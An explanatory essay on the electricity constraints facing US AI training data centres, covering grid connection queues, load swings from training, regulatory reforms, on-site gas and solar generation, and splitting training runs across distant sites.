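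An essay in Works in Progress argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but has difficulty getting it to them. When power is scarce, its price rises and private developers want to build more plants. They have proposed so many that every US grid has more generating capacity waiting to connect than its customers use at peak demand. The obstacle is the connection queue, which is almost free to join and handles projects in the order they applied, however unlikely they are to be built. The essay proposes auctioning places in faster connection studies. It also proposes letting plants connect before grid upgrades are finished if they agree to switch off when the lines are full, as plants in Texas already do.

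The essay's best evidence comes from the grid operator PJM, where suppliers paid $14.7 billion in 2025 to secure enough capacity for peak demand, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. Many gigawatts of renewable projects had been waiting in PJM's connection queue for five years or more. The essay reports that connecting 30% of them would have cut the bill by 63%.

However, most projects in the queues are phantoms, according to the same essay, so the size of the queues is poor evidence that easier connections would get the plants built. In 2025, PJM failed to buy enough capacity for its projected peak, and ERCOT forecasts a shortfall in summer 2028. Both are shortages of generation, though better connections might have prevented them.

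CSIS, by contrast, estimates that the US as a whole has effectively no spare generating capacity, because it counts only the capacity likely to be available at the peak. Total capacity grew by 172 gigawatts between 2010 and 2025, but much of the new capacity was wind and solar, while coal plants closed, and CSIS estimates that effective capacity stagnated. PJM counts only 13% of a solar farm's capacity towards the peak, compared with 78% of a gas plant's. On those figures, a data centre with a firm gigawatt connection needs about 7.7 gigawatts of new solar panels or 1.3 gigawatts of new gas plants, and gas turbines also have long waiting times.

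Both accounts can be right, because CSIS is describing peak demand, while the argument that the grid has idle capacity is about all the other hours. A data centre that draws full power at the peak probably needs its grid to have more generation as well as better connections. If it can cut its demand for those few hours, the main obstacle is delivering power to the site.

### Why training is an unusual load

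The chips in a training run work in step, so their power draw rises and falls together. It is high while they multiply large tables of numbers and drops while they wait for data from one another. These swings take milliseconds. Ontiveros and colleagues also describe longer dips. The chips pause when the software saves a copy of the model, and a network problem can stall them all for a few seconds. When a run ends or crashes, demand can fall to almost nothing and stay there until the operator starts another job.

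Meta's engineers reported instant swings in power demand on the order of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3 on a cluster of 24,000 chips. The cluster's computing hardware needed only about 30 megawatts. Bashir and colleagues expect demand at today's largest sites to change by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second.

Power plants can't follow changes this fast. A fossil-fuel plant typically raises or lowers its output by 5 to 50 megawatts a minute, so even a quick one would need two minutes to make up for a 100-megawatt jump in demand. In the meantime, the heavy rotating parts of all the generators on the grid absorb the difference. If demand rises, they slow down slightly, and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal level (60 cycles per second in North America). If demand drops, they speed up and the frequency rises. Wind and solar farms feed the grid through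 electronics, which have no heavy rotating parts, so grids that rely on them have less of this buffer.

Fast swings in a training site's power draw can change the voltage nearby, which may damage motors or make other equipment shut down. If the swings repeat at certain rates, they can make a power plant's turbine vibrate and wear out its shaft. A reliability official in Texas has compared AI data centres to steel mills, whose power demand also changes suddenly, but the largest training sites draw far more power than other industrial loads with such fast swings.

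There is little direct evidence of harm to other customers so far. *Certificates without Electrons* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) estimates that AI causes 0.5 to 1 extra outages a year near data centres. But companies seldom disclose when and where they train, so the estimates rely mainly on model release dates. The researchers could confirm training details for only four models. Release dates are a poor guide to when a site's power use was fluctuating, so the study provides little evidence about training in particular.

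### The Northern Virginia event

In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused about 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre load to drop off the grid within seconds, leaving generators producing too much power. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, compared the event with the sudden loss of a large nuclear plant, although that would have left the grid with too little power. The local utility, Dominion Energy, prevented a major outage.

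Ontiveros and colleagues explain how a small fault can lead a data centre to disconnect from the grid. When a branch or a squirrel causes a short circuit, an automatic switch cuts the line for a moment and then reconnects it. If the fault is still there, the switch repeats the cycle, and voltage dips over a wide area each time. A data centre's backup batteries can easily cover one dip, but after several in a row, the control system may classify the grid as unreliable and move the whole site to its diesel generators. The computers keep running, but the grid loses a very large load.

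The event shows a risk of any large load that is sensitive to voltage, though Bashir and colleagues use it to illustrate the dangers of AI training. The disturbance began on the grid, and a building of e-mail servers with the same backup settings would have reacted the same way. Large training sites increase the risk by putting a gigawatt or more of load under one set of controls.

In May 2025, ERCOT engineer Yunzhi Cheng presented simulations of a similar fault in West Texas. At least 1.5 gigawatts of data centres disconnected in every case he modelled, and in the worst case all 2.5 gigawatts then in the region disconnected. His colleague Luis Hinojosa calculated that the Texas grid would become dangerously unstable if it suddenly lost more than 2.6 gigawatts of load, or 2 gigawatts in West Texas alone. Suddenly losing two sites as large as Abilene would exceed the West Texas limit.

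### Steadying the load

The cheapest remedy for the swings in power draw is software. Meta's engineers had the chips run dummy calculations when they would otherwise have been idle, to keep their power draw steady. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the wasted electricity costs tens of millions of dollars a year for a gigawatt site. That is small compared with the cost of the site, but the dummy calculations also use power that the developer has struggled to get.

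Batteries steady the flow of power from the grid while wasting little energy. They charge when the chips' demand drops and discharge when it jumps. xAI installed Tesla's large battery units in Memphis for this purpose. Supercapacitors, which store less energy but respond very quickly, can handle the shortest swings in demand.

A synchronous condenser is a large spinning machine that supplies no energy of its own but adds the inertia the grid lacks. One for a gigawatt site would cost $10–20 million. In Cheng's simulation, adding one at every data centre in West Texas still left between 1.3 and 1.9 gigawatts at risk of disconnecting. Solving the Virginia problem instead means requiring data centres to stay connected through brief voltage dips and to reconnect gradually if they disconnect.

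As of June 2026, no continent-wide standard required this. Thomas and Matevosyan point out that data centres did not have to register with NERC, while 11 of its standards applied to wind and solar plants as small as 20 megawatts. NERC was working on rules for large loads.

### Cutting demand at the peak

If a data centre agrees to use less power when the grid is short, the utility can connect it without building for its full demand at the peak. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new load the United States could take on this way in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regions that together account for about 95% of the country's peak demand. For each region, they took the highest past seasonal peaks as the most its power system could serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour and assumed it would give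 up whatever exceeded those peaks:

> curtailment rate = energy the new load gives up in a year ÷ energy it would use at full power all year

The researchers increased the new load until this rate reached a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.25%, the regions could take 76 gigawatts in total, about a tenth of US peak demand. They could take 98 gigawatts at 0.5% and 126 gigawatts at 1%.

A rate of 0.25% is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. Most of the cuts would be partial, so they would be spread over about 85 hours. A typical cut would last less than two hours, and in nearly nine out of ten of the 85 hours, the new load could keep at least half its power.

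For comparison, EPRI projected that US AI data centres, including existing ones, would need more than 50 gigawatts by 2030. But the national total is less useful for planning a very large site. The Duke study found room for about 10 gigawatts in ERCOT at the 0.5% limit, and a single training run of the size forecast for 2030 could use all of it.

The estimate is probably too high for several reasons. The study assumes that power can flow freely within each region, but a data centre may depend on a line that is already full. It also assumes that the grid can still supply its past peaks, though old plants have closed since some of those peaks occurred. This objection is serious because CSIS found that effective capacity has stagnated and may have declined. Other customers will also use some of the spare capacity. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov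 that data centres account for only about half of the growth in demand. Finally, an average of two hours is little help to a utility planning for a winter storm that strains the grid for three days.

The main idea holds despite these objections, because a load that cuts its demand when the grid peaks needs less new capacity wherever it is. But the objections suggest that many data centres would have to cut demand for longer than the 0.25% figure implies, and that utilities need to study each location separately.

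Trials of cutting data centres' power use on request have so far been small. In 2025 the software company Emerald AI tested a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips in Phoenix, Arizona, and cut its power by 25% for three hours during high demand, while the most important jobs kept running at an acceptable speed. A gigawatt site would have well over a thousand times as many chips. The same year, Google agreed with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce its machine-learning work when their grids are strained. This suggests that at least one large developer finds such terms tolerable, but a few contracts are not enough to predict how a whole region's data centres would behave in an emergency.

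### Whether training can pause

Training can usually pause more easily than inference, because no user is waiting for an answer and developers already save copies of the model regularly so that they can resume after a fault. Losing 22 hours of full power, about 0.25% of a year, would delay a 100-day run by less than a day. If a gigawatt site costs $30 billion and its equipment lasts five years, each year of use is worth about $6 billion, so the lost hours would cost only about $15 million.

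A large site would have to cut its power use gradually, because a sudden stop would itself disturb the grid. Slowing some of the chips delays the rest, so the operator would probably slow or pause the whole training run. A crash during the restart could delay the run longer than the reduction did. Many sites also do several kinds of work and may be able to stop only part of their load.

A company can also make inference flexible by sending users' requests to a data centre in a region where power is plentiful, provided it has idle chips there. But demand for AI follows people's daily routines, and may be high in the afternoon, just when air conditioners are straining the grid. Companies are therefore more likely to offer to cut training first.

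Developers may still prefer a firm connection if they can get one soon enough, since a utility could cut their power more often than they expected. But when firm service would take several years, connecting sooner is worth losing a few days a year.

### The new connection rules

US regulators have begun to change the rules, but few of the changes have taken effect. On 18 June 2026 FERC, the federal regulator of electricity transmission between states, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large loads within 60 days. The reforms it wanted included faster studies, protection for other customers from the costs, and new services for loads that can cut their demand. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new customer with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site. Bloomberg Law's *US Acts to Accelerate Power Grid Hook-Ups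 for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the stated aim was to handle requests within 90 days.

FERC's six show-cause orders did not themselves change any rules, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act.

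FERC has treated proposals for flexible demand differently depending on their design. It approved a plan by the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States, to offer large loads a connection without guaranteed power. But on 9 October it rejected most of PJM's plan, which would have cut power to large loads that had not brought matching new generation. FERC found that this intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*.

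PJM and other operators filed new proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). This makes sense because a power plant next to a data centre can reduce the upgrades that either would need alone. If the study took one year instead of 34 months, the wait in the example would fall from a little over five years to about three and a half. Even a 90-day study would leave a wait of more than two and a half years, nearly all of it for the transformer.

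Texas makes its own rules because its grid operator, ERCOT, is not among the six operators. A state law, SB6, requires anyone seeking to connect 75 megawatts or more to disclose any similar requests they are making that could lead them to change, delay or withdraw the project. In June 2026 the state's utility commission approved a new process for studying requests in batches, starting with Batch Zero. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue, and ERCOT delayed the first batch. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that projects could lose access to the grid if they failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community.

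In September the commission adopted weaker connection standards than it had proposed in March. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that it dropped a non-refundable fee and gave projects more time to meet deadlines for energising. More time is reasonable when a transformer can take years to arrive. But the fee would have made duplicate requests more expensive, and without it Texas has to rely more on developers' disclosures to identify which of the 474 gigawatts requested are for genuine projects.

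## Generating power on site and the cost of waiting

A developer who cannot get a grid connection in time can build a power plant next to the data centre. Few did so until recently, because electricity from a small private plant usually costs more than grid power. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) count 75 gigawatts of binding orders for generating equipment at AI sites, including about 20 gigawatts placed in the second quarter of 2026. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry. They expect on-site plants to power only about 3 gigawatts of computing hardware in the United States by the end of 2026.

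Most developers plan to run the site on its own generators until the grid connection arrives, then keep them as backup. Some plan to stay off the grid permanently. Meta designed its Ohio campus never to connect to the PJM grid, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*.

### What waiting costs

The chips in a leading data centre cost roughly ten times as much as its power, so a developer can pay much more for electricity without raising the total cost much. If chips cost 10 and power costs 1, tripling the price of power raises the total from 11 to 13, or by 18%.

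A power plant for an off-grid site costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, according to Holbrook and colleagues. If a data centre costs $30 billion per gigawatt of total power and lasts five years, one with a gigawatt of IT power loses about $7 billion of value for each year it stands finished but without electricity. The power plant costs about as much as eight months of that delay.

Estimates based on revenue make waiting look even worse. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, estimate that renting out AI computing brings in $10–12 billion per gigawatt a year, so starting a 200-megawatt site six months early is worth $1–1.2 billion. Holbrook and colleagues write that a gigawatt used to sell access to a leading model can bring in $100 billion a year, enough to cover the cost of the power plant in 20 days. That figure applies to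 the best-selling models at today's prices, and a training run earns nothing until it ends. The rental figure is a better guide to what power is worth for training, because a developer could rent the chips to someone else instead of training on them.

### Gas turbines, engines and fuel cells

Nearly all the large on-site plants use natural gas. The costs and most of the waiting times below come from Pandey and colleagues and date from December 2025. Part of the row for large turbines is more recent.

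| Equipment | Size of one unit | Wait for a new order | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | about 400 MW | delivery in 2031, with about two years to build the plant | about $2,500 |
| Aeroderivative turbines (adapted jet engines) | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months, then 2–4 weeks to install | $1,700–2,000 |
| Small industrial turbines | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 |
| Gas engines | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 |
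| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW | weeks to install after delivery | $3,000–4,000 |

Utilities prefer large turbines because they waste the least fuel. In a combined-cycle plant, the hot exhaust boils water to drive a second turbine, and the plant turns more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity. But buyers wait years for them. GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers, had 116 gigawatts under contract in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). EUCI reported that the company shipped 3 gigawatts in a single quarter and signed up 20. The cost in the table is an analyst's estimate that GE Vernova's chief executive called a practical illustration of the market, according to Utility Dive.

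Small turbines burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour, but ordinary trucks can carry them. According to *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026), a 30-megawatt mobile unit can be ready within a day of reaching the site. The delay is in manufacturing, because four Western firms make most of the blades and vanes, which need exotic alloys, and also supply jet engine makers. Some buyers have started reselling their places in the queue. In one public case, the new buyer paid 16% above the fixed price, or 46% above it with all costs included.

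Gas engines work like car engines and run cooler than turbines, so they need less of these alloys. Many more companies can make them, and they have become the most popular choice for new AI sites. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which was about to start up in September 2026, has more than five hundred engines of 4.25 megawatts each. But gas engines need a lot of maintenance. Pandey and colleagues calculate that a 2-gigawatt plant of 5-megawatt engines could need almost 40 services a week.

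Fuel cells make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction, without burning it. Bloom Energy has nearly all the orders. Installation is quick and the cells emit little besides carbon dioxide, but their stacks last only five or six years. Fuel cells also need supercapacitors to follow the sudden swings in a training run's power demand. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that one planned 2.45-gigawatt site would need about 1.6 gigawatts of supercapacitors. The largest existing installation they cite has 58 megawatts.

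The US grid delivers power 99.93% of the time, and a private plant can match that only with spare machines. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a 200-megawatt site has 26 engines of 11 megawatts each. Three are on standby, and the other 23 run at about 80% of full power so that they can make up the loss if one fails. With 400-megawatt turbines, the same site would need a second turbine as a spare. Training sites need fewer spares because training runs can pause. Many of Meta's new AI data centres aim to have power only 99% of the time and have no backup generators.

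### Solar panels and batteries

Solar panels need no fuel, pipeline or air permit, and the United States can make or import plenty of them. Epoch AI puts US panel manufacturing capacity at 55 gigawatts in mid-2025, compared with about 40 gigawatts of panels installed in 2024. But panels produce nothing at night and little in bad weather, so Epoch AI counts only a fifth of their capacity as supply for data centres. Two gigawatts of panels also cover about as much land as Manhattan.

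Running a site on panels and batteries alone also creates an electrical problem. During a short circuit, an engine or turbine sends out five to ten times its normal current, which trips the breakers. Inverters, the electronics that connect panels and batteries, supply at most about twice their normal current, which may be too little to trip the breakers. Developers can fix this by adding spinning machines, but these add to the cost.

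The best working example is a small site in Sparks, Nevada, which Crusoe, a data-centre developer, and Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, run on 12 megawatts of solar panels and used electric-car batteries. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, but the site has the grid as backup. A gigawatt of computing would need a system hundreds of times larger.

### Colossus in Memphis

In 2024 xAI (now SpaceXAI) built Colossus 1, a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in about four months. The grid could supply almost none of the power at first, so the company rented 16-megawatt turbines and brought in 34 truck-mounted gas engines instead of waiting for new machines.

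During training, power demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Such swings wear turbine shafts, so xAI added 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries.

xAI began Colossus 2 in March 2025 by buying a warehouse nearby. According to SemiAnalysis, the site had about 200 megawatts of cooling equipment by late August, and Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had taken 15 months to install as much at their own site. xAI put the power plant nearby in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state border. Mississippi let the company run "temporary" turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026, the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines.

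Gas turbines emit carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Under federal rules, a simple turbine plant that could emit more than 250 tons of either in a year needs a full review, which can add years. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant with pollution controls, emitting 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, would reach the limit at about 259 megawatts. At that rate, 1.2 gigawatts running all year would emit about 1,160 tons. Training can increase these emissions because modern burners stay clean only above roughly half power, and their emissions jump if a sudden drop in demand pushes them below that. The batteries in Memphis therefore help to limit air pollution as well as wear.

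xAI moved quickly partly because it ran turbines before regulators had reviewed their emissions. Opponents are challenging Mississippi's exemption in federal court. In January 2026 the EPA confirmed that federal emission standards cover turbines much smaller than xAI's, even portable ones. In *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?*, the economist Paul Krugman cites Memphis as a reason to doubt the popular idea of making data centres supply their own power.

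Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus for OpenAI, has had trouble getting permits in New Mexico, a stricter state. The developer split its turbines into two plants and asked for an emissions limit of 248.9 tons at one of them, 1.1 tons below the federal threshold. State officials replied that they could not enforce such a small margin. After about 7,155 public comments, the developer withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, but in August the state's supreme court suspended the new permit process. The gas pipeline, which was due in August 2026, is also late, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027.

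### Counting the computing lost to delay

A study from November 2026 puts speed and cost on one scale. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, compared four ways of powering the same training site at 4,317 locations across the continental United States:

- solar panels and batteries supplying alternating current (AC)
- solar panels and batteries supplying direct current (DC)
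- an off-grid gas turbine plant with diesel backup
- a grid connection

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current (DC), which is also what chips use. An alternating current (AC) design converts the power to AC and back, which wastes energy and requires inverters. Newkirk and colleagues found that a DC design cut the cost of electricity by 18% on average, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. About half the saving came from lower energy losses and half from equipment the site no longer needed.

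The modelled site has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a peak demand of about 131 megawatts, which each off-grid plant has to meet in at least 99% of hours. In West Texas, DC solar costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour and AC solar costs 33. Long cloudy spells affect the cost of solar more than average sunshine does. Solar power costs 21 cents at a dry site in Colorado and 61 cents at a foggy one in northern California, though both get about the same sunlight over a year. On electricity cost alone, the grid is generally cheapest, and gas is cheaper than solar in most places at large scale.

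The researchers then added the value of computing lost before the power arrives:

> lost computing = idle chip-hours × rental price of a chip-hour
>
> speed-adjusted cost = (construction + operating costs + lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

They discounted both costs and electricity by 7% a year, so that later years count for less. At their rental price of $2.40 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips would lose $2.1 billion a year. Each chip uses about one kilowatt on average, including cooling, so using solar power at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of grid power at 6 cents would add 21 cents per chip-hour, or about $184 million a year for the site. The revenue from starting one year sooner would cover that extra cost for more than 11 years.

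Newkirk and colleagues assume that solar takes two years and a grid connection two and a half to five, depending on the region. They assume gas takes four years, with three for the turbine to arrive and one for the construction that can't start until it does. With these delays, DC solar is cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. If gas takes only three years, solar is cheapest in about 55%, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%. The grid does best where power is cheap and connections are quick, as in East Texas, where industrial power costs under 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a connection takes about three years.

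The comparison is weakest in its assumptions about the gas plant. The researchers left out gas engines, which Pandey and colleagues say take 15–24 months, about as long as solar. They also assumed that small turbines take three years to deliver, the same as large ones. Since gas power already costs less than solar at most large sites, a gas plant ready in two years could be the better choice at many of the sites where the comparison favors solar. The 85% figure compares solar with turbines that take three years to arrive, which developers are mostly not waiting for.

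The value of lost computing is also debatable, because the calculation uses the full rental price for idle chips and ignores what a developer saves by buying them later. The grid and DC solar break even at a median of $1.61 per chip-hour, so if the true loss were below that, the grid would be cheaper in more than half the locations. But a leading developer may value its chips well above the rental price. The study also leaves out the cost of upgrading the grid, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is.

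Several of the model's assumptions favour solar. One is that a developer can get hundreds or thousands of acres without delay. Another is that the equipment that protects DC systems from short circuits is available, though some of it is not yet on the market. Using a typical year's weather adds a smaller error, since designing for real years raises the median cost by about 4.5%.

The modelled site, at 131 megawatts, is about an eighth the size of the largest sites today. Solar costs hardly change with size in the model, but larger gas plants cost less per megawatt, so a gigawatt site would favour gas more than these results do. The results support choosing a fast source of power more strongly than they support choosing solar. Even with faster gas plants, the grid is the best choice in only 9% of locations, although it usually has the cheapest electricity.

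### Sources for later years

Nuclear and geothermal plants could run day and night without burning gas, but few new ones will be ready before the 2030s. Baranko and colleagues, cited by Newkirk and colleagues, judged that the supply chains for small reactors and advanced geothermal plants were unlikely to mature in time for near-term demand. Developers can instead buy power from existing reactors. Amazon's planned 1.2-gigawatt site beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas should reach full capacity by 2032. But the number of such plants is limited, and a data centre that takes their output leaves less for everyone else. According to Epoch AI, geothermal start-ups promise hundreds of megawatts by 2028, and geothermal plants could plausibly add 40 gigawatts by 2035.

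Some companies propose putting data centres in orbit, where solar panels can stay in sunlight almost all the time. The companies would have to launch every panel and chip, and large radiators to shed the heat, so solar panels in orbit are unlikely to supply gigawatts this decade.

### Months or years

Epoch AI's forecast that power would add months rather than years to construction depends largely on gas power. In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated from the production plans of GE Vernova and Siemens Energy that they would produce more than 200 gigawatts of turbines by 2030, about twice what it expected US AI data centres to need. Many of those turbines will go to other customers, and most will go to other countries. But it argued that AI companies could outbid other buyers, use smaller turbines, or combine gas with solar power and flexible demand.

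Horton (2026), who worked on energy policy in the British government for eight years, disagrees in *AI is going to run out of power*. She accepts that solar panels and batteries could quickly supply a 100-megawatt data centre, but not one of a gigawatt or more. She argues that a private network of that size needs high-voltage transformers just as the grid does, and these have recently taken five years or more to arrive. Manufacturers are also wary of building enough factories, because demand collapsed after an earlier boom in which US companies added more than 200 gigawatts of power plants between 2000 and 2005. In 2005 the transformer maker ABB closed factories and cut 10% of its transformer staff.

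Her claim about transformers is too strong. Ghosh and colleagues set out a plan in which a site's first phase runs on gas generators and batteries at 13,200 or 34,500 volts, without a main high-voltage transformer. All the equipment for that phase can arrive within about 24 months. The main transformer arrives about a year later, to prepare for the grid connection. This is an engineering plan tested in simulation, but the higher voltage could also supply a larger site. One 3,000-ampere circuit at 34,500 volts carries about 180 megawatts, so six could carry a gigawatt. A plant built around 400-megawatt turbines would be harder to run this way.

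Five years is also at the long end of the estimates. Even the largest transformers take an average of 144 weeks, or just under three years, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). Ghosh and colleagues allow three to just over four years.

Horton is right that the shortage of electrical equipment also affects private plants, which still need smaller transformers and switchgear. Holbrook and colleagues think these are overtaking generators as the main constraint. An OpenAI manager told The Information that transformers were so hard to get that the company had almost considered assembling its own. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect supplies to fall well behind demand as early as 2027 (Trapnell 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*), and data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the gap (Tuddenham 2026,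 *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). The Johns Hopkins study's lead author says that well-funded data-centre developers can pay a premium for speed. That supports Epoch AI's point about AI companies, but in a shortage the premium mostly moves a transformer from one buyer to another, so utilities and their customers wait longer.

The evidence that manufacturers are cautious about expanding is mixed. GE shipped more than 60 gigawatts of turbines in 2001, but between 2017 and 2022 its output fell below 10 gigawatts a year. In October 2025 the company saw no reason to expand beyond 20 gigawatts a year. By mid-2026 it planned to increase output to 30 gigawatts a year by 2030, about half its 2001 peak, and its chief executive would not predict orders for 2032. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* suggests that orders had slowed a little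 by November. Engine makers have been bolder. INNIO, which makes the engines at Shackelford, plans to increase output from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to about 10 in 2030. SemiAnalysis counted 12 manufacturers with large off-grid data-centre orders in late 2025 and 22 by September 2026.

Epoch AI therefore seems to have been wrong about large turbines, whose queue now runs to 2031, up from 2028 when it wrote, but right that developers would find alternatives. Horton also cites a Bloomberg report that only a third of the 12 gigawatts of campuses planned for 2026 was under construction. This is weak evidence that power is holding construction back, because developers announce many sites they never build, and sites can be late for other reasons.

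A well-funded developer that orders engines when it starts building a gigawatt site can have power in about two years, roughly when the building is ready. Permits or pipelines may add months to that, as in New Mexico. Horton's argument is stronger for the ten-gigawatt sites that some forecasts imply for 2030. Powering one such site, with a few spare engines, would take more than a year of INNIO's entire planned output.

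## Splitting one training run across many sites

A developer who cannot get ten gigawatts in one place could build several smaller sites and train one model on all of them. Dedicated optical fibre lets chips exchange results fast enough over long distances, and newer training methods need far less of this exchange. Both weaken the usual view in the field that the largest pretraining runs can't be split across sites because their chips have to exchange results constantly.

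### Why training has favoured one place

The chips in a training run work in step, so they have to combine their results after every batch of data. During pretraining they do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, so even short delays add up.

Distance adds delay because a signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre. It crosses a 200-metre building in about 1 microsecond and 1,000 kilometres in about 5,000. Microsoft gave its Fairwater data centres two storeys to pack the chips closer together, according to the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

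How much the delay matters depends on how the developer divides the work. The largest models don't fit on one chip. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each large multiplication, so they exchange results many times within a batch and have to be close together. In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and works on different data, and the groups need to exchange results only once per batch. A developer can therefore use tensor parallelism inside each site and data parallelism between sites.

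### Data parallelism step by step

With several sites, each step of training goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the weights.
2. The software divides the batch among the sites in proportion to their computing capacity.
3. Each site uses its share of the data to calculate a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the change needed to reduce the model's error.
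4. The sites exchange their gradients and average them, giving more weight to sites that processed more data.
5. Every site applies the same change to its weights, so the copies are identical again.

Apart from rounding, the averaged gradient is the same as the one a single site would calculate from the whole batch, so splitting a run this way may slow training but doesn't make the model worse.

Engineers at NVIDIA reduce the traffic between sites by exchanging gradients in three stages. The chips at each site first add up their gradients, so that each chip holds the site's total for a different part of the model. Each chip then exchanges only that total with the other sites, and finally the chips at each site share the results among themselves.

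In 2025 NVIDIA tested splitting a training run across sites, using a model with 340 billion weights. It trained the model first on 3,072 chips in one data centre, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres apart. The split run reached more than 96% of the single-site speed, and utilisation fell from 51% to 49%. NVIDIA has an interest in selling chips for more sites, and the test was about a thousandth the size of a ten-gigawatt run.

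### A design for ten gigawatts

In October 2025 Epoch AI worked out how to split the ten-gigawatt run described earlier across 23 sites. Each site would be a data centre next to a gas power plant with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The plants lie between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia, and a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect the data centres.

The model in the example has 72 trillion weights, of which it uses 4 trillion at a time, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Bigger batches mean fewer exchanges between sites. But beyond a certain point, the critical batch size, adding data to a batch hardly improves the gradient. Bergsma and colleagues (2025) found that this size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. Extrapolating from their results, Epoch AI arrived at 1.1 billion tokens:

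> 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million updates
>
> 100 days ÷ 1.8 million updates ≈ 4.8 seconds per update

Epoch AI wanted communication between sites to lengthen the training run by no more than 5%, or five days. Each update takes about 5 seconds of computation, so the sites have under 250 milliseconds to synchronise.

A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometres of fibre. At 16 bits for each of 72 trillion weights, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits), which a connection of 6 petabits per second can send in about 190 milliseconds. The total is roughly 220 milliseconds.

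A network carrying six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic, would cost about $410 million. That is less than 0.2% of the $240 billion that the buildings and chips would cost. The whole cable route would cost about $290 million, and the switches at the 23 sites another $120 million. Burying a cable costs about $53,000 a kilometre, while the 120 pairs of fibres inside it cost less than $7,000.

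The power supply is a weaker part of the design. Epoch AI calculated each plant's spare capacity from its average output over a year. The plant with the most to spare, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could because it runs only when demand on the local grid peaks. A data centre next door would have to give up much of its power in those hours. Epoch AI thinks these plants are unlikely to provide that much capacity, and uses them to indicate how much power is available nearby.

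### Testing the design with a smaller batch

The batch size is the assumption that matters most to the timing, and 1.1 billion tokens is far larger than developers are known to have used. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million. With smaller batches, the sites have to synchronise more often:

> extra time = number of updates × time per synchronisation

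The table keeps everything else in the design the same and assumes that the chips do nothing while the sites synchronise.

| Tokens per batch | Updates | Computation per update | Extra time on a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds | 5 days |
| 550 million | 3.6 million | 2.4 seconds | 9 days |
| 63 million | 32 million | 0.27 seconds | 81 days |

Halving the batch does little harm, but with DeepSeek's batch size the run would take nearly twice as long. Tripling the bandwidth would reduce the delay from 81 days to 32, but it would cost about $300 million more and take up most of the network capacity of the servers at the smallest site. Even with unlimited bandwidth, the travel time of the signals would add nine days, and a developer would have to choose sites closer together to reduce that.

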